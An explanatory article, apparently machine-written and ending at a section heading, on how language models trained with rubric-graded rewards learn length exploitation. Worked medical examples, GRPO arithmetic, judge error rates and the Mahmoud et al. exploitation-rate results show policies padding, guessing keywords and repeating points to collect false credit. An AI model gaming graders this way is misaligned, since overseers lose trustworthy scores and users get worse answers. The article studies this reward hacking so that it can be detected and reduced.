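# Length exploitation in reinforcement learning from graded rewards: why long, repetitive answers score well on lists of criteria

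## How open-ended answers are graded and turned into rewards

Length exploitation is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to write longer answers because the extra text raises its reward, without a matching gain in quality. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use this method for open-ended tasks such as medical advice and scientific explanation, where the grader often uses a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. With such a list, adding a sentence may raise the score and seldom lowers it.

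### One question, one rubric, two answers

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints an example from its medical training set, with the question and a reference answer. The patient is a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. His pH is 7.05, his PCO2 15 mmHg, his bicarbonate 5 mEq/L and his base deficit −40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

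Suppose the policy writes two answers. The short one reads, in full: "The full deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Replace only part of it at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous: give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." The long one recommends the same dose for the same reason. It starts by repeating the patient's age, weight and blood values, notes that a base deficit of −40 indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution, gives the calculation in words and then again in figures, and ends with a summary that states the dose for the third time.

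| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | 3 | met | met |
| Works the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 into the explanation | 3 | not met | met |
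| Notes that −40 mEq/L indicates severe acidosis | 2 | not met | met |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | avoided | avoided |

The brief answer misses two criteria. One, worth 3 points, requires repeating blood values that the person asking has just supplied, and the other, worth 2 points, requires a remark that most doctors would not need.

An answer can escape the penalty in the last row, on overcorrection, by adding a sentence about the risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, from absence criteria, which reward an answer for keeping something out, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. The sign of the weight does not determine which type a criterion is. The overcorrection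 row works like a presence criterion, even though its negative weight makes it look like a penalty for bad content.

### Reward models and judges

Much of mathematics and programming doesn't need this kind of grading. A program compares the final number with the known answer, or runs the code against tests, and the reward is 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues treat that case as a rubric with a single criterion. A program could also search the two answers above for "150 mEq", but it would give full marks to an answer that reached the dose by dangerous reasoning. Comparing answers with a reference answer doesn't solve the problem either. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Health-SCORE* that a reference answer is only one example of a good response, while clinical quality has several dimensions and depends on the context. Answers like these therefore need a grader that can read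 them.

One option is a reward model, a neural network trained on many pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. It then gives any new answer a single quality score. Nobody has to write down what "better" means, but Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call such scores opaque because they do not show why an answer scored high or low. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features, including response length.

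The alternative is a judge, a general language model that receives the question, the answer and grading instructions. Without a rubric, a judge can give one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. With a rubric, it usually returns a yes or no for each criterion and a short explanation, so a developer can see which sentences earned the points. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using rubric rewards to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer, and to grade reasoning that a check of the final answer alone would miss.

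### From verdicts to a score

The judge's verdicts still have to become one number. The rule that Mahmoud and colleagues use is:

reward = (weight of positive criteria met + absolute weight of negative criteria avoided) ÷ total absolute weight

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the total absolute weight is 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 23. The brief answer gets 17 points from positive criteria and 1 for avoiding the negative one, so its reward is 18/23, or 0.78. The long answer gets all 23 points, so its reward is 1.00.

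Under other versions of the rule, the brief answer still scores lower, but the size of the gap changes. Gunjal and colleagues trained with category weights instead of the numerical weights in the table. Essential criteria were worth 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls 0.9, with pitfalls reworded so that avoiding the mistake earned the credit. They divided the credit earned by the total available, which gives the brief answer 0.81 and the longer one 1.00. Yang and colleagues used no weights. A positive criterion adds 1 when the answer satisfies it, a negative one subtracts 1 when the answer commits the fault, and the reward is the average over all criteria. On this rubric, the brief answer scores 0.57 and the longer one 0.86. None of these formulas has a term for the length of the answer.

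Many of the medical experiments in this field report scores on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the judge, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that this judge agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other. This is reassuring for evaluation, but the agreement was measured on answers from models that had not been trained to score well with this judge. Such training changes the answers, so the agreement may not hold for them.

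Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer earns the points of each positive criterion it meets and loses the points of each negative criterion it triggers. The total is then divided by the sum of the positive points available, so an answer earns nothing for avoiding a fault. The brief answer above would score 17/22, or 0.77, and the long one 22/22.

Scores can also fall below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. The graded answer mentions fluid resuscitation (+7), leaves out the specific dose of clotting factor (+8 missed), and never tells the clinician to call for emergency help. The last omission counts twice, because it misses a +10 criterion and triggers a −10 criterion. The score is (7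 − 10)/25, or −0.12.

Published accounts differ on how HealthBench scores are clipped. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, keeps negative scores and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode of Ravichandran and colleagues, who were evaluating their own company's product, clips each answer's score before averaging. For two answers scored −0.5 and 0.5, the official method gives 0 and the other gives 0.25, so HealthBench figures from different papers are not always comparable. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that a later version, HealthBench Professional, also adjusts each score for response length.

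### One training step

A reward only matters to the policy through the update that follows it. Most rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A step begins with one prompt, to which the policy writes several different answers, the rollout group. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt. The judge scores every answer in the group. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

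advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An answer has a positive advantage if it scored well relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) in these answers more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set amount in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

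Subtracting the mean turns an absolute grade into a comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation can then give a better answer a larger advantage when the difference in rewards is small than when it is large. Suppose that in a group of 16, fifteen answers match the brief one and score 18/23, while one adds that −40 indicates severe acidosis and scores 20/23. The rewards differ by 0.087. The group mean is 0.788 and the standard deviation is 0.021, so the longer answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If eight answers instead score 0.2 and eight score 0.8, the gap is about seven times as large and may separate harmful advice from sound advice, but the better answers each get an advantage of only 1.

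The size of the gap does not affect the result of the first calculation. When one answer in a group of 16 scores higher than fifteen equal ones, its advantage is the square root of 15, whether it leads by 0.087 or by 0.001. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general pattern that advantages become larger as the rewards in a group vary less. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which *OR Else* (2026) explains as protection against dividing by zero or nearly zero. The constant dampens the effect only when the differences are tiny. If all sixteen answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

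The same normalisation makes the choice between the two scoring rules matter less. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Let P be a rubric's total positive points, N its total negative points without the minus sign, and s an answer's unclipped HealthBench score. The reward of Mahmoud and colleagues is then (P × s + N)/(P + N), which only rescales and shifts s. Apart from the effect of the small constant in the normalisation, both rules therefore produce the same policy update. Clipping each answer's score at zero would break this equivalence, because all negative scores would become zero.

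GRPO in its usual form also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the answer that adds the remark on severe acidosis also ends with a redundant summary, the update reinforces both. Over many groups, this effect averages out if summaries are equally common in low-scoring answers, but training still favors summaries if the policy tends to produce them together with extra points.

### Rising rewards and the length a task needs

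*Rubrics as Rewards* was an early demonstration that the whole procedure works. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, using reference answers as a guide, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They also built a science set of similar size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one variant, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. In another, which did best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's overall mark without a rubric, this variant produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

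The larger gain, on HealthBench, is less certain because GPT-4o-mini graded those answers too, so any habit that fooled the judge in training could also raise the test score. The smaller multiple-choice gain is more convincing, because adding more points to an explanation does not make a wrong option right. Another result relevant to length is that removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes are worth penalising, so the negative criteria it wrote were too vague to have much effect.

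These doubts concern reward hacking, in which the reward rises during training while the quality it should track stays flat or falls. Length exploitation is the form of reward hacking in which extra text raises the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues, who use "reward hacking" in the same sense, found that answers grew much longer under rubric training, but a higher word count alone does not establish exploitation.

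Some tasks need longer answers. Adding one sentence to the start of the answer about the haemophilia patient, telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, would have raised its HealthBench score from −0.12 to 0.68 and might have saved the patient's life. Reciting the acidosis patient's blood values back to the doctor raises the reward by 0.13 but barely improves the advice. One of HealthBench's seven themes, response depth, tests whether an answer has the level of detail that the task and the user call for, so an answer can fail by being too brief or too long. To tell exploitation from useful detail, an experimenter needs a measure of quality that does not come from the reward being optimised.

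## Why a reward for listed points pays for extra text

### The break-even condition

Suppose the policy has finished an answer and could add one more sentence. The sentence has a probability p of meeting a criterion of weight w that the answer has so far missed. It also has a probability q of triggering a penalty of weight v, perhaps because it states something false or strays from the question. On average it gains p × w points and loses q × v points, so it raises the expected reward whenever

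p × w > q × v

The usual scoring rules divide an answer's points by a total that depends only on the rubric. This shrinks the gain and the loss from an added sentence by the same factor, so it does not change whether the sentence raises the score. The sentence's length matters only because a longer sentence has more room to meet a criterion or to make a mistake.

Suppose a rubric has ten positive criteria worth 1 point each and one negative criterion worth 2, for a total absolute weight of 12. A sentence with a 0.3 chance of meeting a positive criterion (p) and a 0.1 chance of triggering the negative one (q) gains 0.3 × 1/12 = 0.025 in expected reward and loses 0.1 × 2/12 = 0.017, a net gain of 0.008. Without the negative criterion, the total weight falls to 10, the gain rises to 0.03 and the loss disappears. Any sentence with some chance of meeting a criterion then raises the expected reward,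 even if the chance is one in a thousand.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics in which every weight was positive and most of the weight was on presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something. An added sentence could therefore lose points only by breaking one of the few absence criteria, which reward an answer for leaving something out. They think this imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it might become bloated, tangential or subtly false.

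### Why penalties deter less than their weight suggests

A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, so a penalty applies only once. An answer with one irrelevant sentence loses 2 points, and a second irrelevant sentence does not increase the penalty. Adding many sentences can therefore raise the score even when adding any one of them alone would not.

If p in the example falls to 0.15 and the answer misses nine of the ten positive criteria, adding one sentence gains 0.15 points on average and loses 0.20. Adding nine sentences, each aimed at a different criterion, gains 1.35 points on average. If the nine risks are independent, the probability that at least one sentence triggers the penalty is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, for an average loss of 1.23 points. Adding nine sentences therefore raises the expected score, even though adding only one lowers it. Training can lead the policy to add all nine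 because it compares whole answers, and some of the sampled answers will be much longer than others.

GRPO's normalisation also weakens penalties. If one answer's reward differs from fifteen equal ones, its advantage is +3.87 or −3.87, however large the difference. Suppose that only this answer has the extra sentence, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 again. It scores higher than the others if the sentence meets a criterion without triggering the penalty, which happens 27% of the time, and lower if the sentence triggers the penalty, which happens 10% of the time. Its average advantage is 3.87 × (0.27 − 0.10), or about +0.66. If the penalty rose from 2 points to 10, the sentence would reduce the expected reward by 0.7 points, because it would gain 0.3 and lose 1.0 on average. But the two percentages would stay the same, and so would the average advantage. This is an extreme case. In a group whose rewards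 already vary widely, a heavier penalty does make the advantage more negative, and the break-even condition is a better guide.

### What single edits earn

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive without training a model. Researchers made one kind of edit at a time to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in reward. The reward was a weighted sum over criteria, on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, which gives an idea of the noise.

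| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Only the first change had an effect larger than the noise. Adding the needless test did not lower the score because no criterion penalized it, so the loss term q × v was zero even though the sentence could harm a patient. Deleting the most important advice barely lowered the score because it was one criterion among many. An answer that drops the decision and adds a name scores about 6 points higher.

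*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to the weighted sum, which gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet. A correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated may earn equal credit, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder is easy to add. In the break-even condition, w is the same for both and p is far higher for the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about what the objective rewards, not as a proof that training will lead models to add easy points.

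The effect of naming an item depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. In the same edits on science questions, naming an item did not detectably raise the reward, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left it unchanged. Science criteria tend to require a piece of work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and a name alone does not satisfy them.

Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion covered raised the reward in every domain, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Because the reward can change only through the criteria, the judge must have counted the new material towards criteria on related points. The averages do not show how often it was right to do so. The same additions lowered a separate score for redundancy by 25 to 38 points, but the training reward did not include that score.

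### Why repetition can pay

A perfect judge would give no extra credit for repeating a point, because each criterion counts only once. Real judges make errors, which can raise the score of a repetitive answer in two ways.

One reason is that extra text can earn false credit. Suppose an answer does not meet a criterion but contains a sentence close to it, and the judge wrongly accepts such a sentence with probability 0.1. If the answer contained five such sentences and the judge's errors were independent, the probability of an undeserved point would rise from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

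That calculation assumes that the five attempts are independent, which is an idealisation. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge read the whole answer and returned its verdicts on all the criteria in a single call, rather than judging five sentences separately. One judge's errors are also correlated. If its reading of a criterion determines whether it accepts a certain phrase, repeating the phrase makes no difference. Suppose the judge accepts a near miss half the time on one criterion in five and makes no errors on the rest. The average error rate is still 0.1, but five attempts now succeed only 19% of the time. Positive correlation of this kind puts the true figure between 10% and 41%.

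Rewording each attempt may make the errors less alike and raise the figure. But if an error is systematic, repetition is unnecessary once the model has learned the phrase that triggers it. Training against an exploitable judge can therefore produce repetitive answers, or just answers full of a few favoured phrases.

Repetition also makes a judge less likely to miss a correct point. If a judge overlooks a correct statement 10% of the time, stating the point once earns the credit with probability 0.90 and stating it twice raises this to 0.99, again assuming independence. The long answer to the acidosis question gave the dose three times. A careful judge would credit the first mention, but the other two carried no penalty and might earn the 5 points if a less careful judge missed the first.

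Error rates of this size are realistic for the cheap judges that many developers use. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical answers with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts, and did the reverse in 6.8%. These are shares of all verdicts, so the probability of false credit on a criterion that an answer misses must be higher than 10.3%. The figures are for whole answers and don't show how much each restatement adds.

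### Four forms of extra text

Extra text can earn reward through four different flaws, which need different remedies. The acidosis question from the medical training set can illustrate all four.

| Form | Example | Flaw that pays for it | When it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| More true points | Noting that a base deficit of −40 indicates severe acidosis | A criterion pays its full weight even if the point hardly helps the reader | The answer meets every criterion that the policy is able to meet |
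| Guessed points | Listing six possible causes of the acidosis in case the rubric mentions one | Deductions for wrong or irrelevant material are missing or small | The expected loss exceeds the expected gain |
| Restatement | Giving the dose three times | The judge makes errors that another mention can exploit or correct | Another mention no longer changes the verdict |
| Boilerplate | Adding headings and advice to consult a specialist | Similar criteria recur across prompts, so the same text fits many of them | The answer contains one copy |

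True points are the difficult case, because a good teacher or doctor also adds them when an answer is too thin. The reward is wrong only when it gives the addition more weight than a reader would. A more accurate judge does not help here, because every verdict is already correct. Greater accuracy does remove most of the reward for restatement, but not the reward for boilerplate if the rubric really requires a disclaimer.

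Guessing is common because the policy cannot see the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues gave it only the prompt during training and kept the rubric for the judge. A writer who knows that naming some cause will earn a point, but not that the cause is kidney failure, has a reason to mention every plausible cause. The more specific the hidden criterion is, the longer the list has to be. The resulting list of guesses can look the same as a list of well-founded points.

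The limits in the last column of the table are weaker than they look. Once every answer in a rollout group meets every criterion, the reward no longer pushes the policy towards longer answers, but it doesn't push it towards shorter ones either. An 800-word answer and a 200-word answer can both score 1.00, so padding that the policy has already learned tends to stay. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model can counteract this padding, but some developers switch that penalty off, as in the main runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

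A token limit does stop the growth. In those runs the limit was 8,192 tokens, and a length penalty rose steadily from zero at 4,096 tokens to 0.5 at the limit, or about 0.00012 per token. The sentence in the first example had a net gain of 0.008, so it would still be worth adding in the penalised range if it had fewer than about 68 tokens, as most sentences do. At the limit itself, a new sentence has to displace an old one. The policy then does best with the text that earns the most points per token, which may well be a string of names rather than an explanation.

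### Nuggets and the price of length

Information retrieval researchers faced this problem long before language models wrote answers. They distinguish recall, the share of wanted items that a response includes, from precision, the share of items in the response that are wanted. A rubric whose criteria only check whether certain points are present is a weighted measure of recall.

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for questions such as "What is mold?". Six contractors submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions. For each question, a human assessor listed "nuggets", which are facts that can be marked as present or absent, and decided which were vital. The assessor then looked for the nuggets in each response and counted each one only once, even if it was repeated.

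Voorhees rejected recall as the only score, because a system could return the entire document collection and get full marks on every question. Ordinary precision was no use either. It requires a count of all the facts in a response, and assessors in a trial found this too difficult to be workable. So she used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget found, vital or not, gave the response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer one the formula was

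precision = 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length

The final score combined this with recall on the vital nuggets:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The pilot used β = 5. Voorhees calls this value arbitrary, but it reflected the assessors' emphasis on content and the crudeness of the length measure.

Her example is a response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which contained two of the three vital nuggets and three nuggets in all. Recall was 2/3 and the allowance 300 characters. The fragments came to fewer than 200 characters, so precision was 1 and

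F = 26 × 1 × 0.667 ÷ (25 × 1 + 0.667) = 0.675

Padding the response to 600 characters without adding a nugget lowers precision to 1 − 300/600 = 0.5, but lowers F by only 0.017, to 0.658. If the padding happens to contain the missing vital nugget, recall rises to 1, the allowance to 400 characters and precision to 0.67, which raises F to 0.98. Padding therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 5% chance of including the nugget. With β = 1, the short response scores 0.80, while the padded one scores 0.57 if it misses the nugget and 0.80 if it includes it, so padding can at best match the short response. A length term removes the incentive to guess only if the penalty for extra length is large enough.

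The pilot's results fit this. With β = 5, the two best systems wrote 936 and 1,121 characters on average, but the system that wrote the most, averaging 1,237, came sixth of eight. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system averaging 165 characters rose from fourth place to first. Her scores ranked the systems much as the assessors' overall impressions did, which is some evidence that a length allowance can work. But the allowance penalizes a false sentence no more than a true but unnecessary one.

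The method was due to enter the question-answering track of TREC, NIST's annual retrieval competition, in 2003. NIST's *Proceedings* for that year list definition questions as one of three types in the main task, each evaluated separately. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) revived nuggets, using language models to write the list and search the answers for its items. Its score measures only recall. This may do little harm when comparing systems that were not trained on the score, but using it as a training reward would bring back the problem that the allowance was meant to solve.

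Voorhees borrowed the idea of using length from the evaluation of automatic summaries. ROUGE, the standard measure in that field for many years, began as a recall measure too. It counts how many of the word sequences in a human-written summary reappear in the machine's summary, so a longer summary has more chances to match. The contests that used ROUGE therefore set a length limit for each task, so that systems competed on what they could fit into the same space. This works well if one length suits every input, as it roughly does for news summaries. But medical questions range from a yes-or-no query to an emergency, so a single limit would be too high for some and too low for others.

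### Repeated essays and lists of keywords

An early case of repetition earning marks comes from e-rater, a program that the testing organisation ETS developed to score essays. Powers, Burstein and colleagues tested it in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). The program scored essays on a weighted combination of writing features, such as organisation and vocabulary, rather than on a list of required facts.

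Researchers invited writing experts to submit essays that would fool the scoring program e-rater, after telling them how it worked and which cue words it focused on. According to a 2014 compendium from ETS, 27 people wrote 63 essays, which e-rater and two trained human readers then scored from 1 to 6. The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and it did so for 26 of them. The two strategies that produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' were repeating the same set of paragraphs several times and repeating a paragraph with a slightly reworded opening, a few substituted words and the remaining sentences in a different order. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, reports that some essays with whole repeated paragraphs received a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers.

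These writers were trying to deceive the grader and had a description of its method, so the experiment reveals weaknesses in the program but doesn't measure how often ordinary candidates used them. A policy in training has no motive to deceive and no such description, but it makes many thousands of graded attempts, and training makes any habit that happens to score well more common.

FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a less formal case. A pupil in Virginia tested his school's ETS scoring system by filling an essay's opening paragraph with one repeated sentence about wanting to see if the program worked. The essay got a 4, the highest mark. This is a single anecdote from a group that campaigns against this kind of testing, but it is consistent with the experiment.

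ETS responded in two ways. In a summary of the 2001 study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters without scoring it. On the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, ETS used e-rater only to check the human reader's score. If the two scores differed, a second person read the essay, and the final mark always came from people. Even so, the ETS compendium describes later research suggesting that e-rater tended to overvalue long essays, a separate problem from the copied text that the filter caught.

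In the first autumn of the Covid-19 pandemic, a student and his mother found that an automatic grader rewarded guessing. The grader belonged to Edgenuity, an online learning platform for American schools, and marked short written answers. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reports that the son of Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, received 50 out of 100. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* adds that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his work, so Simmons realised that no teacher had read it. By trial and error, they found that two full sentences followed by every keyword that might apply scored 100% on every assignment.

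Edgenuity's published rule explains why this worked. As The Independent quotes it, an activity graded by keywords earned 0% if the response contained none of them and 100% if it contained at least one. A wrong word lost no marks, so v was zero and every guess raised the expected grade. If each of five words has an independent one-in-ten chance of being on the list, the pupil gets full marks 41% of the time, the same figure as for five restatements. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here, because the words differ and the program only checks for a match. Words after the first match added nothing, but the pupil could not know which word would match, so it made sense to write them all.

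Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that some pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box. More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform at the time, although short answers made up only a small part of the work. Teachers could review the automatic grades, but pupils complained that teachers did not appear to do so.

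## How judges credit text that does not meet the criterion

Edgenuity's program looked for keywords by design. A language-model judge is supposed to check meaning, whatever words the answer uses, but judges often credit answers that have the right words without the right content.

### Words as evidence of meaning

*MetaRubric* (2026) distinguishes covering a point from satisfying a criterion, using the example of a criterion that requires an answer to state a study's sample size correctly. An answer with the wrong number covers the requested information but does not satisfy the criterion. A judge that only checks for the words "sample size" next to a number will pass both the right answer and the wrong one.

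A doctor who writes "rapid overcorrection" in reply to the acidosis question is almost certainly explaining a risk. A judge that relies on the phrase will therefore usually be right about ordinary answers, and will agree closely with careful graders when tested on them. During reinforcement learning, if an answer contains the phrase without the explanation and still scores well, the update makes similar answers more common. The phrase then becomes weaker evidence that an answer explains the risk than it was before training. This account is an inference from judges' verdicts, since the experiments described here did not examine what happens inside the judge.

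Some of the clearest evidence on word matching comes from research on search engines. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade how well passages answered a search query, and compared their grades with human assessors' grades. The passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected and 74% for those it rightly accepted. The other eight models showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that the shared words caused the errors, because passages on the right topic share more words with the query and are also harder to judge.

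Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of answering a query from the effect of repeating its words. They took passages that both people and the models had marked as irrelevant and added one sentence at the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, by saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. Another included the words but no answer, saying that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. A further version repeated the query.

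The empty sentence about word grouping raised the grades. With Gemma-3-4B it raised them about as much as the real answer did, but Qwen-3-8B still gave most of the passages a zero. Repeating the query had a larger effect and led Gemma to give most of the irrelevant passages the top grade. All four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the stronger ones were less affected.

Yu and colleagues also found that a paraphrase of the real answer, placed in front of an irrelevant passage, usually scored only 1 or 2 out of 3. They interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning, but a 2 may be the correct score. On the standard scale, as Alaofi and colleagues print it, a 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query, and a 2 is for one in which the answer is hidden among extraneous material.

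Some rubrics also give the judge keywords. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) defines a format in which each criterion has a description, a list of required elements and a list of expected keywords. The policy never sees the keywords, but a judge that does can easily look for them instead of reading the answer closely.

### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much false credit a policy learns to collect. Credit is false when the training judge marks a criterion as met but stronger judges disagree. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain they made two runs that differed only in the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that makes fewer errors but costs substantially more to run.

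A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers at regular intervals, but training never used their grades as the reward. Every judge received the same grading prompt, so differences between verdicts on the same answer come from the models, not their instructions.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers. The table gives the results for the two judges they trained with and one they did not.

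| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medical | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

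In every row, the judge is too generous more often than it is too strict. Generous errors matter more in training, because a policy can learn to collect undeserved points.

These figures understate the problem because they are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answer met. The panel gave the untrained policy a reward of about 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science, so the policy missed most criteria. If those rewards roughly match the share of criteria met, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 14% of the criteria that answers missed in medicine and 28% in science. On the same assumption, more than a third of the points it awarded in medicine and more than two fifths in science were false before training began.

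Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges, including the panel members, with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per domain on answers from older GPT-4 models. On macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, the panel members reached 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both, as close to the experts as the panel members were, so when the panel rejects a point that GPT-OSS-120B credited, it is far from certain that the panel is right. The panel's disagreements with GPT-4o-mini are better evidence that the judge made an error.

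### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to the same 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. These are the newly credited criteria. The exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

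Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2. The whole panel accepts the criterion worth 5 and rejects those worth 4 and 2. On the criterion worth 3, two members reject and one accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues count only unanimous rejections, so the exploitation rate is (4 + 2)/14, or 43%. A less cautious measure that required only two rejections would give 9/14, or 64%.

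| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting levels give little evidence of what the policy learned, because GPT-4o-mini gave many false points from the start, and a verdict that changes between two checkpoints often concerns a borderline answer, where errors are most likely. The rise is more informative, but it could mean either that the policy is collecting more false credit or that it is running out of criteria it can actually meet, so that a steady number of errors makes up a larger share of the new points.

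The rewards help separate these causes. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy improved at first. By step 450 the panel's reward had fallen to 0.36, while the training judge's reward was still rising. If the policy had only run out of real improvements and false credit had not grown, both rewards would have levelled off. Answers also grew longer under both training judges, and more so under GPT-4o-mini.

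Scores on HealthBench, which involve neither the training judges nor the panel, show a similar pattern. The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The panel gave both higher rewards than the 7-billion version, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

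### What earned the false credit

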